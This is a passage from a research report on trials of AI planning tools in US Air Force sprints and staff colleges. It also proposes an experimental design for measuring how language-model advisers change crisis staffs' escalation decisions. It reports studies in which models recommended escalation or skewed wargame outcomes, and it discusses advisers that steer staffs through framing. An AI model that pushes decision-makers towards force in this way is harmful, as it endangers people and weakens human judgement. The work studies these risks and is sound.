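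Even a fair version of the comparison would not show how well an assisted crew would do. A crew needs only one viable plan. If it drafts three, as Claude reported for the operators in DASH 2, and each has an independent 48% chance of being viable, at least one will be viable about 86% of the time. A crew that can recognise its viable plan would therefore do far better than 48%. An assisted crew could also do better than the software's 97% by catching its mistakes, or worse by choosing one of its few bad plans.

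Some crews in DASH 3 did work with the tools. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Henley does not report how many of the plans that officers built from these outputs were viable. The organisers may well have the data, and that number would be more useful than the 97% for judging how a tool affects a staff.

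Henley does not say whether the 97% includes plans that cloud or storms would have made unworkable. In DASH 2, the software overlooked the weather. In DASH 3, the simulation could not fully include weather, so human organisers announced events such as airfield closures. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. He also warned about language models unfamiliar with military jargon, which suggests that some of the tools used language models, but the accounts do not show whether the tool that scored 97% did.

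### Linked tools and allied crews

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. Six companies and a military team took part, and each simulation linked three tools from different developers. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second matched weapons and other capabilities to those actions, and a third added the supporting forces. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools and gave operators the same screen whichever company's tool was running. Space Force members joined the crews for the first time.

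The only figure for a crew's performance is one captain's estimate, quoted by Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. A week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and with the tool they completed five or six. But during that week the team had gained experience, and developers sitting directly behind the operators had rewritten the software in response to their comments. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, published in July 2026, Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results.

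MASH tested tools in sequence, with one tool's output becoming another's input, as would also happen in a crisis staff. If three linked tools are each right 90% of the time, and nobody catches their independent errors, the chain is right about 73% of the time. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. At 97% per step, a fully automated chain of 13 would be entirely right about 67% of the time. Officers who check the intermediate results could do much better, but checking uses up some of the time the software saves. The published accounts of MASH do not report error rates for the chain or the time crews spent checking it.

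The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a crew of Air Force battle managers, led by a Space Force officer, who did baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools. The laboratory's software displayed measurements during each run, but the article gives no results. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may shoot. Ohlund described a move beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" towards ambiguous problems that force officers to weigh trade-offs. The earlier events lacked such problems, and adding them would bring the series closer to crisis decisions.

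Canadians served in DASH 1, and Canadians and Britons served in DASH 3. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, that the Canadians and Britons in DASH 3 rotated through the same positions as the Americans. The published DASH 3 figures pool all three nationalities, so they can't show whether officers from different armed forces used the tools differently. Four allied nations observed MASH but did not take part.

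British and Canadian personnel also took part in Capstone 2025, a separate event that the same squadron held in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025) explains that DASH explores future concepts, while the capstones test tools that are nearly ready for use. The squadron used Capstone 2025 to refine Maven Smart System, a platform that American forces use for targeting and command, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence specialists. AI Spectrum India's *Capstone 2025 showcases AI as cornerstone of next generation military command* adds that a link to a British network let the organisers test a British AI tool alongside the American ones. This is useful preparation for a multinational study because it shows that allies can run their own software in a shared scenario.

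### Language models at two staff colleges

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College held five exercises during the 2024–2025 academic year in which students planned whole operations. In four of them, a small number of students had access to a language model. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, draws on student surveys and the supplier's records of how often students used the model.

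Students used the model most at the start of planning, especially during mission analysis, when a staff works out what the task requires and what might affect it. They used it less as they moved on to developing and comparing courses of action. Those who kept using it in later steps rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suspect that these students were self-selected and benefited from persisting, so the ratings do not show that the model was better at later tasks.

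The students were also readier to use the model when they worked outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when he was assigned as a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked within their own specialties, felt less need for the model, and often found its answers redundant. That exercise also had bigger staffs and came at the end of the year, so expertise may not be the only reason they felt less need for it.

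Asking for help with an unfamiliar subject is sensible, and the student officers knew that language models make mistakes, but they relied on the model most where they were least able to spot an error. An artillery officer would probably notice a wrong firing range, but might accept a wrong estimate of how much fuel a port can handle. In a crisis staff, a naval planner might similarly ask the model how the other side's leadership is likely to interpret a blockade. If the Marine pattern holds there, a staff with plenty of expertise could still send its riskiest questions to the model, because the people asking aren't the ones who know the subject.

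When students had a question or disagreed about an option, they often asked one another instead of using the tool. Others were enthusiastic at first but had little experience with language models, and became frustrated when they struggled to get anything useful from this one. Chapa and Cantu recommend training, ready-made prompts and fixed points in planning when a team must consult the model. These changes would increase use but also alter what a trial measures. Requiring consultation would show what the advice can do when officers have to look at it, whereas the Marine exercises came closer to showing how officers behave when they are free to ignore it.

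The exercises cannot show whether the model improved or damaged anyone's work, because they had no comparison group and the college did not judge success by the quality of the plans. They do provide evidence about officers' use of the model, which matters because a study that gave a model to half of its staffs might find no difference between the halves simply because most of the officers who had it never opened it.

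Before a staff recommends a course of action, it usually tests the plan in a war game, playing it through move by move against an imagined enemy. In a trial described in Small Wars Journal, the Army Command and General Staff College used a language model to adjudicate this game. The officers who ran the trial used a large general-purpose model, comparable to GPT-4.1, and gave it Army doctrine, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities.

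For the first course of action, the staff gave the model a detailed prompt that listed every friendly action. The results consistently favoured friendly forces, and people had to step in repeatedly to keep them realistic. For the second, the staff ran two copies of the model side by side, one with the same kind of detailed prompt and one with a short prompt that gave only the main effort and key tasks. The officers found the results from the short prompt far more realistic. They concluded that too much detail had restricted the model's ability to reason for itself. A simpler explanation is that the detailed prompt contained much more information about friendly actions than about enemy ones.

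This was one comparison on one plan, and the officers who judged its realism knew which prompt had produced each result. The finding still matters for advice, because any staff knows its own plan in detail but has to guess at the opponent's. If it describes both to a model adviser as fully as it can, its own plan will again get more detail, and the model may rate that plan too highly.

The trial also produced a rare account of a staff changing its mind after questioning a model. In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five companies. In the model's result, the battalion kept 75% of its combat power and the enemy was reduced to 40%, which the officers thought too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the response listed the air support, attack helicopters and artillery that the scenario had made fully available. The officers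 realised that they had assumed much weaker support.

The officers then reran the turn with different assumptions. The battalion kept 65% of its strength when only the artillery was weak, 70% when only the air support was weak, and 55% when both were. The officers took this as proof that the model's original logic was sound. The model's answers did move in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, but there was no independent estimate to show whether 75% was right. The article reports a single result for each set of assumptions, and a language model can give different answers to the same question, so differences of five or ten points may mean little.

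The officers may well have been right to change their minds, since the model had exposed an assumption they had not noticed. But a plausible explanation for a wrong estimate could have persuaded them too, and the trial had no way to distinguish the two cases. A study could do so by planting some errors in the model's advice and recording whether questioning the model makes officers more or less likely to find them.

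### From tactical plans to crisis decisions

Together, the trials show that much of the practical work of a staff study is feasible. The DASH organisers have repeatedly recruited serving personnel, including allies, and had them work through a simulated battle with and without software within two weeks. They have measured the participants' speed and scored their plans, and the unclassified setting let outside companies take part. The Marine exercises add usage records from officers who planned in groups with a language model. The results also suggest that AI tools are fast and capable enough to help with tactical planning, though the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

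A crisis decision has a different standard of success. In DASH, evaluators can check much of a plan against known facts, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel and the weapon suits the target. When foreign vessels crowd a warship, firing on them and holding fire can both be viable in that sense. The better choice depends on how the other government interprets the move and responds. A tool could therefore score 97% on viability even if it recommended escalation every time.

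The tactical trials also begin after leaders have made some of the choices that a crisis staff has to prepare. DASH 2 started from a target that someone had already decided to destroy, so the task did not include the option of leaving it alone. DASH 1 was closer to a crisis decision because it covered which actions were permissible and desirable, as well as which were possible. But the published results count valid solutions without separating strikes from rescues or resupply, so they can't show whether the software made crews more likely to choose force.

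Speed is also harder to interpret. A battle manager who finds a suitable weapon in seconds may save an aircraft, but a faster answer helps a staff advising a president only if the staff uses the saved time well. A staff that receives its options in one minute instead of 19 could use the other 18 to ask how the adversary might misread each option, or it could recommend a strike 18 minutes sooner. The published DASH and MASH results do not report how crews used the time they saved.

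## How should assisted and unassisted staffs be compared?

A study of model advisers should measure how much adding an adviser changes a staff's decisions. For escalation, this is the difference between how often staffs would escalate if all of them had the adviser and how often the same staffs would escalate if none had it. No staff can face the same crisis for the first time twice, so researchers have to estimate the difference by comparing separate groups.

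Wargames rarely allow such a comparison. Reddie and Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, wrote in Lawfare that organisers generally run a traditional wargame only once, so there is no control case. League and Dawson reported in War on the Rocks that most of the self-described analytic wargames they had reviewed lacked sufficient control baselines and did not adequately quantify statistical significance.

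### From the model's advice to the staff's decision

Let *b* be the rate at which unassisted staffs escalate, *r* the rate at which the model recommends escalation, and *f* the uptake. With probability 1 − *f*, a staff decides for itself and escalates at rate *b*. With probability *f*, it adopts the model's recommendation and escalates at rate *r*. Assisted staffs therefore escalate at the rate

(1 − *f*)*b* + *fr* = *b* + *f*(*r* − *b*).

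As a hypothetical example, suppose that unassisted staffs escalate in 20% of crises and the model recommends escalation in 60%. Assisted staffs would then escalate in 24% of crises if uptake were 10%, and in 40% if uptake were 50%. The model's results in a model-only experiment would be the same in both cases, but it would raise the staffs' escalation rate by four percentage points in the first and 20 in the second.

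Experiments like Payne's can provide a value for *r*, but only for their own setup. Lamparth and colleagues found that models made more aggressive choices when asked to simulate a discussion among advisers first than when asked to decide directly. A staff study therefore has to measure *r* with the same model, instructions and briefing that its staffs will use.

The model may also recommend escalation less often than the people it advises would choose it on their own. In a simulated Taiwan Strait conflict described in *Artificial Instinct*, from the National Security Institute, human players consistently tried to raise the stakes, while the model played defensively. If unassisted staffs in such a scenario escalated 60% of the time and the model recommended escalation 20% of the time, an uptake of 50% would lower the rate to 40%. Whether high uptake is dangerous or helpful therefore depends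 on whether the model recommends escalation more or less often than unassisted staffs choose it.

The formula also assumes that staffs adopt escalatory and restraining advice equally readily, and they may not. Suppose the earlier model that recommends escalation 60% of the time advises 100 staffs, 20 of which would have escalated alone. If its advice is unrelated to what each staff would have done, it recommends escalation to 48 of the 80 staffs that would have held back, and restraint to 8 of the 20 that would have escalated. If staffs adopt 10% of the escalatory advice and 50% of the restraining advice, on average 4.8 staffs switch to escalation and 4 switch away from it, so the escalation rate rises only from 20% to 20.8%. If they adopt just 5% of the escalatory advice, the rate falls to 18.4%, even though the model recommends escalation three times as often as unassisted staffs choose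 it.

That result depends on which staffs receive advice that differs from what they would have done. Suppose instead that the model recommends escalation to all 20 staffs that would have escalated anyway and to 40 of the others. It still recommends escalation 60% of the time, but no staff that was about to escalate is advised against it. With the same uptakes of 5% for escalation and 50% for restraint, escalation now rises to 22%. The pattern of disagreement wouldn't matter if uptake were the same in both directions, but a study can't assume that.

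Researchers can measure the pattern by recording advice that the unassisted staffs never see. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls this silent deployment and develops it for tools that give a single recommendation per decision, such as medical alerts. Silent deployment would be less exact with a language model, because the model's advice depends partly on what the staff asks. But researchers could still give the model each unassisted staff's briefing and a standard request for advice, then compare its answer with what the staff decided.

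### Influence without a recommendation

A model adviser can change a decision even when the staff rejects its recommendation. If the model lists five courses of action and four of them use force, the staff may settle on the mildest of the four and feel that it has shown restraint. The model's summary can describe the same ship movements as an exercise or as a rehearsal for a blockade. How the staff uses the time the model saves can also change the advice. The formula leaves out these effects on options, framing and speed.

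In one recent experiment, a model changed group decisions without recommending anything. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 414 people, recruited online, in 138 groups of three. Each group used text chat to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also had two facts that nobody else knew. Any one member's facts made the wrong candidate look best, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling its facts.

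The researchers randomly assigned 46 groups to work alone, 46 to work with a language model that messaged each member privately, and 46 to work with one that messaged the whole group. They did not tell the model which candidate was best. The model followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue against a consensus that was forming too quickly.

Of the 46 groups without a model, 15 (32.6%) chose the best candidate. In each of the two conditions with a model, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true benefit could be small or very large. Groups whose model addressed everyone also revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 for groups without one.

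Some of the improvement may reflect greater agreement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a model were much more likely to be unanimous. The facts in a hiring puzzle favour one answer, so more agreement and more shared information can both raise the score, but a crisis staff that agreed more readily might agree on a strike.

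A study should therefore estimate the adviser's total effect by comparing the decisions of assisted and unassisted staffs directly. Researchers can then use the formula to work out how much of that effect came from staffs adopting the model's recommendations.

### What each arm isolates

A model adviser gives a staff faster access to information, another source of analysis, and the recommendations of one particular model. A study with two arms, one with the model and one without, measures their combined effect. Separating the effects requires more arms, all with the same scenario, briefing and time limit.

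| Arm | What the staff receives | What the arm helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted staff | Its usual documents and tools | The baseline rate, *b* |
| Document search only | The usual materials, plus software that finds passages but writes nothing | The effect of finding information faster |
| Extra human analyst | The usual materials, plus one more person | The effect of additional human work and advice |
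| Model adviser | The usual materials, plus the model in its standard configuration | The total effect of adding the model |
| More cautious model | The same model, with instructions that favour restraint | The effect of the advice's leaning, when compared with the less cautious model |
| Less cautious model | The same model, with instructions that favour forceful action | The effect of the advice's leaning, when compared with the more cautious model |

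The document-search arm separates the effect of access to information from the effect of advice. If staffs with search software change their decisions as much as staffs with the model, the model's recommendations probably matter little. This arm also helps with a common problem in trials of new tools, that people may try harder simply because they have something new. Both arms get new software and training, so this extra effort should affect them about equally.

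Including a staff with an extra analyst shows whether a machine's advice has a different effect from a person's. Córdova and colleagues had no group with a human facilitator because they were interested in the many groups that have to work without one, so their experiment can't show whether a person sending similar messages would have helped as much. A defence ministry deciding between software and another officer would learn more from a comparison with an analyst than from a comparison with no help.

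The analysts should have the same documents and time as the model. Each staff should also have a different analyst, since using one person throughout would make this arm of the study a test of that individual. In another variant, analysts could present the model's text as their own, and the researchers would reveal this afterwards. As in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, this would separate the effect of the advice's source from the effect of its content.

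The two arms with altered models test whether the direction of the advice matters. Changing that direction looks feasible. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) substantially reduced the model's escalation by adding two simple, non-technical interventions to the simulated wargame from an earlier study. Researchers would have to check that such interventions still work when officers question the model at length.

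Comparing a cautious model with a less cautious one also gives a better estimate of uptake than comparing either with unassisted staffs. Suppose the less cautious model recommends escalation in 60% of crises and the more cautious one in 20%, while the staffs that use them escalate in 47% and 27%. The advice differs by 40 points and the decisions by 20, so uptake is 50%. If unassisted staffs escalate in 20% of crises, the formula predicts rates of 40% and 20% for the assisted staffs. Both actual rates are seven points higher because of other influences, such as the options the model listed. A researcher who compared only the less cautious model with unassisted staffs would attribute the whole 27-point rise to the model's recommendations and estimate uptake at 67.5%.

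This calculation is valid only if the two versions have no important differences besides their recommendations. Instructions that favour restraint may also lead the model to list more diplomatic options or describe the adversary more kindly. Researchers should therefore test both versions beforehand and adjust them until they present much the same facts and options.

### Assigning and training the staffs

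Researchers should randomly assign whole staffs to work with or without the model. If only some members of a staff had the model, the others would soon hear its advice, and the study would have no unassisted members to compare. Random assignment can still put most of the experienced staffs in one group, especially when there are few staffs. Randomising within sets of similar staffs, such as those of the same rank from the same college, makes this less likely. Staffs that have finished must not discuss the scenario with those yet to play.

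Switching the model on or off at random for each decision within each staff would need fewer officers. But Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives a biased answer if each assisted decision changes the chance that the next one turns out well. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how users' behaviour changes with repeated use.

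Their framework divides the effect of a tool into two parts. The immediate effect is the change when people first use it. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it before. Their sum is the global effect, the difference between always and never having the tool. Suppose unassisted staffs escalate in 20% of crises, staffs using a model for the first time in 24%, and staffs that have long used it in 40%. The immediate effect is four percentage points, the habituation effect is 16, and the global effect is 20.

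Wang and Baiocchi illustrate this bias in the estimate with a simple model of growing automation bias, in which a staff's reliance on the adviser rises with the share of its earlier decisions that were assisted. A staff that has the adviser for a random half of its decisions gets only half the exposure of a staff that always has it. If escalation followed the same pattern, the estimated effect in this example would eventually be about 12 points, while permanent use would produce an effect of 20.

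Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is the difference in performance between people who have lost a tool they were using and people who never had it. This effect matters in practice because a military staff could lose its model to a cyberattack or a cut cable. To measure all these effects, they propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. This design leaves fewer participants in each group, and when few decision-makers are available, they suggest considering the simpler design, in which each person either always or never has the tool. Staffs are scarce enough that the simpler design will usually be the better choice.

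The staffs with a model need training before the first scenario. Wang and Baiocchi note that assistance can make decisions worse at first and help only once people have learned to use it. Tao's results suggest that the training should include both right and wrong advice. The other staffs should practise with their own tools for just as long, or the assisted staffs will be better prepared.

The length of training affects which effect the study measures. If staffs practise with the model for only an hour, the result will be close to the immediate effect and may miss most of the habituation effect. Where officers already use a model at work, researchers could record each officer's experience and spread experienced users evenly across the arms. Where they don't, researchers could lend the model to the assisted staffs for several weeks before the exercise.

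Some staffs will ignore the model however well they have trained. The main analysis should still count them as assisted. Staffs that choose to use the model may differ from the rest in skill, confidence or workload, so leaving out those that ignore it would undo the random assignment. Usage logs can help explain a small effect without changing the comparison.

Before the first session, the researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing their hypotheses, main outcome, number of staffs and method of analysis. Otherwise, a team that records many outcomes can almost always find something to report. If a response form offers 16 actions and the model affects none of them, 16 independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of producing at least one false positive. The plan should also fix the model's version and instructions, since a supplier's update halfway through would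 give early and late staffs different advisers.

### How many staffs are needed?

Five officers who decide together produce one decision, so the sample size is the number of staffs. The standard formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives the number of staffs per arm as

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

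where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. To detect a rise from 20% to 40%, the study needs about 82 staffs in each arm. With five officers per staff and two arms, that is 820 officers. All six arms in the table would need 2,460.

Smaller effects require far more staffs. If uptake is 10% and escalation rises from 20% to 24%, the study needs almost 1,700 staffs per arm, or nearly 17,000 officers in two arms. No armed force is likely to supply that many. If a trial with 82 staffs per arm finds no significant difference, that could make an effect of 20 percentage points unlikely, but an effect of four points would still be entirely possible, so the trial would not show that the adviser is harmless.

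Low use of the model also raises the number of staffs needed. If a quarter of the assisted staffs never open it and behave like unassisted staffs, a 20-point effect among the others shrinks to 15 points overall. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 138 staffs per arm instead of 82, so time spent training staffs to use the model may help the study more than the same time spent recruiting.

Researchers can get more information from each staff by giving it several scenarios. Decisions by the same staff tend to resemble one another, so six scenarios given to one staff provide less information than one scenario given to each of six staffs. The required number of staffs is the number needed with one scenario each, multiplied by (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*, where *m* is the number of scenarios per staff and ρ is the correlation between any two decisions by the same staff. With six scenarios and a correlation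 of 0.3, the required number falls from 82 to about 35 per arm, or 350 officers in two arms.

This calculation assumes that average escalation across the six scenarios is 20% without the model and 40% with it. It also assumes that no staff drops out, that all pairs of scenarios have the same correlation, and that the outcome of one scenario does not change the next. If the correlation were 0.6, the study would need about 55 staffs per arm. Each added scenario reduces the number of staffs needed by less than the one before, and at a correlation of 0.3 even an unlimited number of scenarios would still require about 25 staffs per arm.

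Some evidence suggests that 0.3 is a reasonable guess. In the Taiwan Strait game, Lamparth and colleagues found that human teams that were aggressive in the first move had a 94% chance of being aggressive in the second, compared with 65% for teams that began by de-escalating. If between 20% and 70% of teams were aggressive in the first move, these figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.25 to 0.4. But both moves were part of the same crisis, so decisions in six unrelated scenarios may be less correlated.

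A crossover design would need even fewer staffs. Every staff would complete three scenarios with the model and three without it, in random order, so its results with the model could be compared with its own results without it. If earlier use of the model had no effect on later decisions and the model affected every staff equally, about 20 staffs in total would be enough, compared with 70 in the two-arm design.

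A crossover requires that earlier use of the model not affect how staffs later decide without it. This condition is hard to meet, because officers can't unlearn what they picked up from the model. Suppose staffs escalate in 40% of crises with the model and in 20% if they have never used it, but staffs that start with the model absorb its way of reasoning and escalate in 30% after losing it. Half the staffs in the crossover start with the model, so the average rate without it would be 25%. The study would then report a 15-point effect when the true effect was 20 points.

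In a safer compromise, every staff first completes three scenarios without the model. Half the staffs, chosen at random, then receive it for the other three, while the rest continue without it. No staff has to work without the model after using it, and analysts can adjust for how each staff behaved beforehand. Under the same assumptions, this design needs about 30 staffs per arm. The staffs that continue without the model also show how much practice alone changes decisions, which DASH 1 could not show.

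### How wargame experiments have reached such numbers

Many wargame experiments are much smaller. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) gave national security professionals scenarios in which an adversary shot down an American aircraft. The scenarios were identical except for whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew, which was assigned at random. All three teams that lost airmen approved strikes in response, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019).

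If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that all three strikes came from teams that lost airmen. But seven teams are enough to show a difference only when the split is almost total. If one drone team had also launched a strike, the chance would have been about one in nine. Lin-Greenberg himself wrote in War on the Rocks that small samples rule out statistical analysis, though they can show trends in how players behave.

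A small experiment that finds no difference may have missed a real one. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups, only one of which knew how far a rival state had adopted AI. The groups' initial crisis responses showed no statistically significant difference, and the report concluded that AI capabilities had no observable effect on strategy. But with 14 or 15 players per group, a difference would have had to be enormous for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, such as 20% of one group choosing a response against 70% of the other. Even that estimate is optimistic, because players in the same room discussed the crisis and so did not choose independently.

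The closest precedent for a large staff study is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), an experiment with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial crisis. The researchers randomly varied whether the team could disable the rival's nuclear command system with a cyberattack, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. This produced four arms of about 29 teams each.

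The researchers reached that size by keeping the game short and easy to repeat. Two scenarios took about three hours. Teams had no live opponent and no adjudication, so every team faced the same second scenario whatever it had done in the first. The facilitator's guide, which the Hoover Institution has published, scripts most of the session so that players have a similar experience everywhere. Over two years, the researchers ran the game 12 times, at military colleges, universities and a national laboratory in several countries, and once online. They also accepted players with varied experience. A little over half were senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience, while 18% were students or at entry level.

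With about 29 teams per arm, a comparison of any two arms would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 55%. But the researchers could also compare all the teams that had the cyberattack with all those that did not. With about 57 teams on each side, that comparison would have had the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 44%. A study of advisers could use the same design by randomly giving staffs a model, an extra analyst, both or neither. Every staff would then contribute to both the model comparison and the analyst comparison, although the results would be hard to interpret if the analyst changed how the staff used the model.

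A simple two-arm study of model advisers would need about 54 staffs per arm, or 108 in total, to detect a rise from 20% to 40%. This assumes that each staff plays two scenarios and that its results in the two have a correlation of 0.3. Lamparth and colleagues eventually reached 48 teams, a little under half of that total.

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, collected more than 400 games with SIGNAL, an online wargame about nuclear weapons. According to a presentation to Connections UK, a wargaming conference, the design made this possible because an online game took 60 to 90 minutes, compared with two to four hours for the board version, and fixed rules replaced an adjudicator. This approach suits questions about how players use a particular weapon, but it is poorly suited to staff work. Staffs read reports, argue over options and write advice, and cutting those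 activities to save time would remove the occasions on which officers consult a model.

The choice of scenario affects the number of staffs a study needs as much as recruitment does. In the first scenario of the cyberattack game, no team used nuclear weapons and 33% put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second, more violent scenario, 9% used nuclear weapons and 81% went on alert. A study could not detect a model's restraining effect on nuclear use in the first scenario, because the rate was already zero. In the second, detecting even a doubling of nuclear use from 9% to 18% would take about 226 staffs per arm. The alert decision in the first scenario is more informative, because a rate of 33% leaves room for a large rise or fall. A pilot with a few dozen unassisted staffs would give researchers a rough estimate of *b* and let them adjust the scenario before recruiting for the full study.

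## How can the information, time pressure and opponent be made realistic?

A scenario needs to be realistic mainly in the details that could change how a staff uses its adviser. Uniforms and a convincing operations room matter less than whether the reports are complete, how soon the leader wants an answer and how the adversary reacts. If every officer receives the same complete, orderly briefing, a model adviser has little to find and few chances to mislead.

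### What the staff knows, and when

In a real crisis, a ship's captain might give one account of an incident while the adversary announces another, and a photograph that could settle the matter might arrive an hour late and reach only one officer. Researchers can reproduce these conflicts and delays with a master list of injects that records, for each one, whether it is true, when the event happened, when the report arrives, who receives it and whether the model can read it. The last entry is easy to overlook. A model adviser might search every document in a shared folder, but it would miss phone calls and remarks across the table unless someone typed them in.

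Psychologists have long used a task called a hidden profile to study how groups handle scattered facts. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave one to 281 groups of five people, who had to choose a city for a sporting event. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, with one point added for each good fact and one subtracted for each bad fact. But the researchers distributed the facts so that the runner-up looked best to each member. Some groups got no help, some got a single reminder to share information, and others had a human or GPT-4o guide the discussion.

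GPT-4o got the groups to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitators significantly changed the final choices. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, by contrast, a model raised the share of groups that chose correctly by 24 percentage points. That experiment used a newer model and smaller groups, and its model wrote only when it rated a message as likely to help, whereas GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered. Researchers running a staff study therefore can't treat better information sharing as proof of better decisions.

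In both experiments, the model had only the scenario facts that people mentioned. A model with access to a staff's folder would have many of the facts from the start. It could help by connecting two reports when no single officer had read both, but it could also give too much weight to the folder's version of events. A fair scenario needs some important facts that only the model is likely to find quickly and others that only the officers know.

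Superiors and allies should intervene too. In the National Security Institute's Arctic wargame, the NATO attachés submitted their countries' priorities and then had 30 minutes to reach a majority consensus. If they failed, the alliance took no action that turn, although individual countries could still act. In a staff study, an ally could ask for a delay, or a minister's office could phone to ask why nothing has happened yet. Every staff should receive the same call at the same point, since an actor who improvises might press some staffs harder than others.

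Doing nothing must be a reasonable choice, especially since games already push players towards action. Lamparth and colleagues designed their Taiwan Strait game so that no option, including inaction, was clearly best. Listing "keep present orders" on the response form is not enough if every pause leads to disaster. In some scenarios, waiting should turn out well, for instance because the foreign ships leave or a clearer report arrives.

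A famous historical crisis would provide plenty of realistic detail, but the model may already know how it ended. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran with models, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Fictional countries avoid this problem, but the model may invent facts about them. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* reports that a model given minimal background on fictional countries produced plausible details about their part in a crisis. This is useful in an open-ended game, but officers in a study of advice would have no outside knowledge with which to catch an invented treaty or naval base. The briefing therefore needs enough reference material on the fictional countries for a careful officer to check the model's claims.

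### The adviser's place in the staff

Researchers have to decide which officers can query the model and whether they share one window. In the CIA's Snow Globe game of April 2025, each of six players had a separate AI assistant. This resembles ordinary office software, but two officers may ask the same question and get different answers without noticing. With a shared window, everyone sees the same answer, though a junior officer might hesitate to ask a basic question in front of the others. In the hiring experiment, private and shared messages worked equally well, but participants rated the shared version easier to use. If a defence ministry has already chosen one arrangement, the study should copy it.

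The model should have access to the same documents as a real adviser would. Staff may know things that the ministry does not allow the model to access, such as a secret source or a private conversation with an ally. The model's advice could then be sensible given its documents but wrong for the crisis. The training before the exercise should tell officers what information the model lacks.

The adviser's instructions can influence its answers even when nobody asks for a particular kind of advice. The Snow Globe players chose from six personas, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Tactician. When one player asked the Tactician about Ukraine, the answer covered short-term and long-term considerations but ended by focusing on Ukraine's immediate role. Three-quarters of survey respondents, probably three people out of four, said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had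 not considered.

Elbaum and Panter measured how much a model's setup can affect escalation. They rebuilt the neutral opening of Rivera's eight-nation game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. They first varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 at a temperature of 1.0 to 3.96 at 0.5 (38% lower) and 3.33 at 0.01 (48% lower).

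They then kept the temperature at 1.0 and added fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800 words of instructions. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions lowered it by 28%, to 4.61, and asking it to write about de-escalation strategies before acting lowered it by 57%, to 2.76. With the de-escalation instruction, nations took no nuclear actions, compared with an average of 0.08 per nation per game in the original setup, or about six across all nations and games.

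Escalation still increased over the 14 days in every version. On the final day, the average escalation score was 11.1 in the original setup, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one model in one opening scenario. Their scores also ignore whether a nation achieved its aims, as they acknowledge, so an adviser that recommended giving in to every demand would do very well.

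Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because it had little safety training and they expected it to escalate readily. The test may have been easier than they intended. The Snow Globe team found that Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation, even when its persona called for something else. Mistral's final score of 11.1 in Elbaum and Panter's experiment was also well below the 26.02 that GPT-3.5 reached in Rivera's neutral opening, if the two studies calculated the scores in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that setup matters, but the 57% reduction may not carry over to the model a staff would use. Elbaum and Panter recommend adding human decision-makers at critical moments in later runs.

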